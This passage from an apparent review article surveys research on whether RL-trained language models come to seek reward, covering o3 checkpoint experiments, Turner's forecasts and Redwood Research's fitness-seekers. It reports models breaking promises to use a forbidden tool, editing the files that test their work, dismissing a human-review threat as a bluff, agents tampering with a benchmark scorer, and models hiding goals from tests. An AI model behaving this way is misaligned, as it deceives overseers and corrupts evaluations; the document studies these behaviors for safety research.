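3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared their code.

If R is the share of answers in a given style, such as using double quotation marks, the measure is:

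gap = R(grader wants the style, leaders oppose it) − R(grader opposes it, leaders want it)

A positive gap means that the grader's wishes have more influence. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how AI systems behaved, so the models had no described behavior to imitate. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users often appeared to favor the grader slightly.

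They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the RL run that produced OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had received safety training. On average over 14 programming tests, the grader's influence grew during the run, while the balance among users, company leaders and a fictional European law changed much less.

In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

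| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task about doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and made the late checkpoint's odds about 68 times as high. The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before it had read any of the documents, so it already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted.

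RL that taught models to cheat strengthened the effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files that tested their work. The average gap in favor of the grader on a simple style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than how to edit them.

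These results count against a simple version of the lifetime analogy. People come to care about their friends before they learn about reward circuits, but the o3 checkpoints became more attentive to the grader as training continued. However, the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Reading the documents may have changed the models in other ways, and more capable models may not be fooled by the documents. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else.

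*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives a simpler demonstration with o3 checkpoints. The instructions asked for one kind of number, while a hint elsewhere in the prompt suggested that another kind would earn a reward. Later checkpoints followed the hint more often. They also responded to hints about a "score" or a "grade", but not to hints about a "cost" or a "loss", so they were not just following every hint. A late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that a human would review its reasoning if it did. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the threat was a bluff.

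The released version of o3 followed such hints less often, probably because of its safety training. That training may have weakened the tendency or taught the model when to hide it. When Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences openly in a prompt, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 recognized the choice between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Low cheating rates elsewhere could also be due to models recognizing that they are being tested.

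Højmark and colleagues review Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which also report evidence from inside the models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than a written remark about grading, because it shows that the representation was helping the model score well. It doesn't show that the model cares about reward above all else, since a student can also get better marks by thinking about the examiner without caring about marks that much.

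*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests an easier way to change a model's beliefs by inserting a sentence about the grader into its reasoning and letting it continue. This would not work for reasoning that the model never writes down.

### Do earlier values offer protection?

According to Turner, most people avoid addictive drugs because they already care about other things. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, set up a rough counterpart of this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They first trained it to follow a written constitution requiring it to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. Then they used RL to reward it for breaking those rules.

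One experiment rewarded models for helping with harmful requests disguised as math problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. Models trained on the constitution reached 60% at that point but caught up by step 120. Models trained on a constitution without the rule against harm learned about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule.

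In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models on coding tasks that allowed cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat. They still cheated less than the original on short writing tasks unlike those in training, so some effect of their earlier training remained.

The models also learned to justify their harmful answers. In 92% of these answers, the models trained on the constitution first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers. Having learned a rule seems to have changed how the models justified the harmful behavior more than whether they learned to behave that way.

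People can protect their values by avoiding situations that would change them, but these models could not choose what to practice. The experiment is therefore more like repeatedly forcing someone to take a drug than offering it to them. Briefly training a small model is also a poor substitute for years of childhood. Even so, developers should not assume that good values taught early will survive later rewards for bad behavior.

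### Turner's forecasts

In his December 2025 essay, Turner described the cheating observed so far as "basically pure specification gaming". He also warned against relying on what models write about reward. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might just mean that it wants to do well, or it might be repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. It might want reward as a means to something else, or it might value reward itself, and only this last case is reward optimization. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), one analysis found an explicit written rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, and the rationale often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

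It is sometimes hard to tell whether a model has tampered with its reward. One reader mentioned a model that was supposed to make a program run faster but instead changed the timer so that it always reported zero. The reader thought this looked like reward tampering. Another replied that the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera, and not part of the function itself.

Turner made two forecasts that published research could prove wrong. In the first, he predicts that nobody will demonstrate an RL-trained system that meets all of these conditions:

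- When it must choose between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across a variety of tasks.
- The behavior comes from standard RL, not from instructions to maximize reward or from training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

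His other forecast covers the possibility that such a system is only acting out stereotypes about AI. It would fail if the conditions above were met and there was good evidence that RL was responsible. That evidence could be the same behavior in a model that had never read about AI, behavior that persisted after researchers removed the stereotypes, or a credible analysis tracing the behavior to RL alone.

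None of the experiments described here meets all three conditions of the first forecast, so the other also stands.

| Evidence | Takes reward over the task | Standard RL | Acts on the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* | In 0.14% of trials | No, the tasks encouraged gaming | Yes |
| Hints about numbers, given to o3 checkpoints | In one artificial task | Yes | No |
| Documents about graders, given to o3 checkpoints | Not tested separately | Yes, followed by the documents | No |

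The test with the broken promise is weaker evidence of reward optimization than it may look, because breaking the promise both completed the task and pleased the grader. Turner's first condition requires the two to conflict. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits flaws in reward models and conceals this, but its developers had trained it to do both.

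METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together to find ways to fool or tamper with a benchmark's automated scorer. This incident is the closest example of the third condition outside a designed experiment, but it does not settle the forecast because nobody had given the agents a clear choice between reward and the task.

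The forecasts are also narrow. A model that always did what it believed its grader wanted, against its developers' wishes, would not count unless it also interfered with the grading. Turner could therefore be right about reward optimization, and developers could still have a serious problem.

### Could a learned policy pursue reward?

Turner's 2022 argument was about simple methods that adjust a policy directly. One reader objected that even these methods can produce a policy that pursues reward, and gave an example with two levers. Suppose a small network always pulls the left lever because that lever gave reward in training. If the levers' rewards are swapped after training ends, the network keeps pulling the left lever forever, because it learned that action and does not pursue reward.

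If the network has a memory, can see the reward from each pull, and was trained with payoffs that were swapped many times, it can learn to change levers after a few failures, even though its weights no longer change. In effect, it works out which lever is better. If the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, each failure on the previously good lever multiplies the odds that a swap has occurred by 4. Starting from a 1% chance of a swap, four failures in a row raise the probability to about 72%.

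This network adjusts its behavior to get more reward, even though it was trained with the same simple method. Language models can do something similar when they run tests, read the results and try again. This behavior doesn't show that they care about reward above everything else, but we can't rule that out from the training method alone.

Other systems optimize a reward by design. The game-playing program AlphaZero earns reward for winning and searches for moves likely to win. Developers can also have a model write several answers and keep the one a reward model scores highest, which selects for a high score whatever the model's goals are.

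A commenter with a background in neuroscience argued that people optimize for reward, but badly, because they imagine only a few vivid consequences of each choice. On this view, a better planner would pursue reward more consistently. But better planning helps with any goal, and the commenter accepted that some very rational people choose against their own reward.

Others who find literal reward-seeking plausible compare it to addiction, in which a few experiences of direct reward can change what someone wants. A low rate of tampering is therefore reassuring only if training does not reward it. For example, the model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* edited its reward about once in 728 trials. If tampering doubled its chance of earning reward, and each round of training doubled the odds of tampering as a result, the model would tamper in more than half of its attempts after 10 rounds. Real training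 would probably be less regular, and developers might notice the tampering and stop it.

### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several similar goals that training could produce. A fitness-seeker is an AI that pursues whatever gets its behavior reinforced or gets it deployed. The main types are:

| Type | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | High reward for the current training episode |
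| Return-seeker | High reward following its current action |
| Influence-seeker | To be the system that developers put to work |

Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode. Every action in the episode then shares that reward, and the first two types behave identically, so nobody could tell them apart by watching a model in training.

Redwood Research considers these goals plausible because a single simple goal would work in every training task. A schemer, an AI that performs well only to gain power for some other purpose, would also do well in training. But it would have to keep reasoning about why it was cooperating, and training might gradually remove this extra step. Redwood Research does not claim that fitness-seekers are certain to arise. An AI with many narrower motives could perform just as well, which is closer to what shard theory predicts.

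One proposed way to detect a reward-seeker is an honest test, in which developers really give an AI control over its own training in a sealed-off computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should do so because it doesn't care what happens to it afterward, while an influence-seeker should refuse because it would lose its chance of deployment. Turner's test, which makes the AI choose between reward and the task, would miss influence-seekers for the same reason. Developers who keep rejecting models that fail such tests might therefore end up with one that hides its goals better.

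Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misbehavior in current models, such as playing down problems in their work, increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. It argues that pure fitness-seekers are safer in some ways than schemers, because they often take little to satisfy and one monitoring another copy of itself would readily report that copy for a reward. The more immediate danger is work that looks good only where someone checks it. This would be especially harmful in AI safety research, where mistakes are hard to detect.

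An AI that seeks reward resembles a student who studies only what will be on the exam. That student has learned from reward during one lifetime, so the lifetime analogy can fit this kind of AI, though the analogy's proponents hope for a different kind.

An influence-seeker wants to be selected, so it is more like a person who cares above all about genetic fitness. Our ancestors could not acquire that goal because they did not know what genetic fitness was. Language models have read about how developers choose, retrain and replace them, so ignorance would not keep them from acquiring the goal of being selected.
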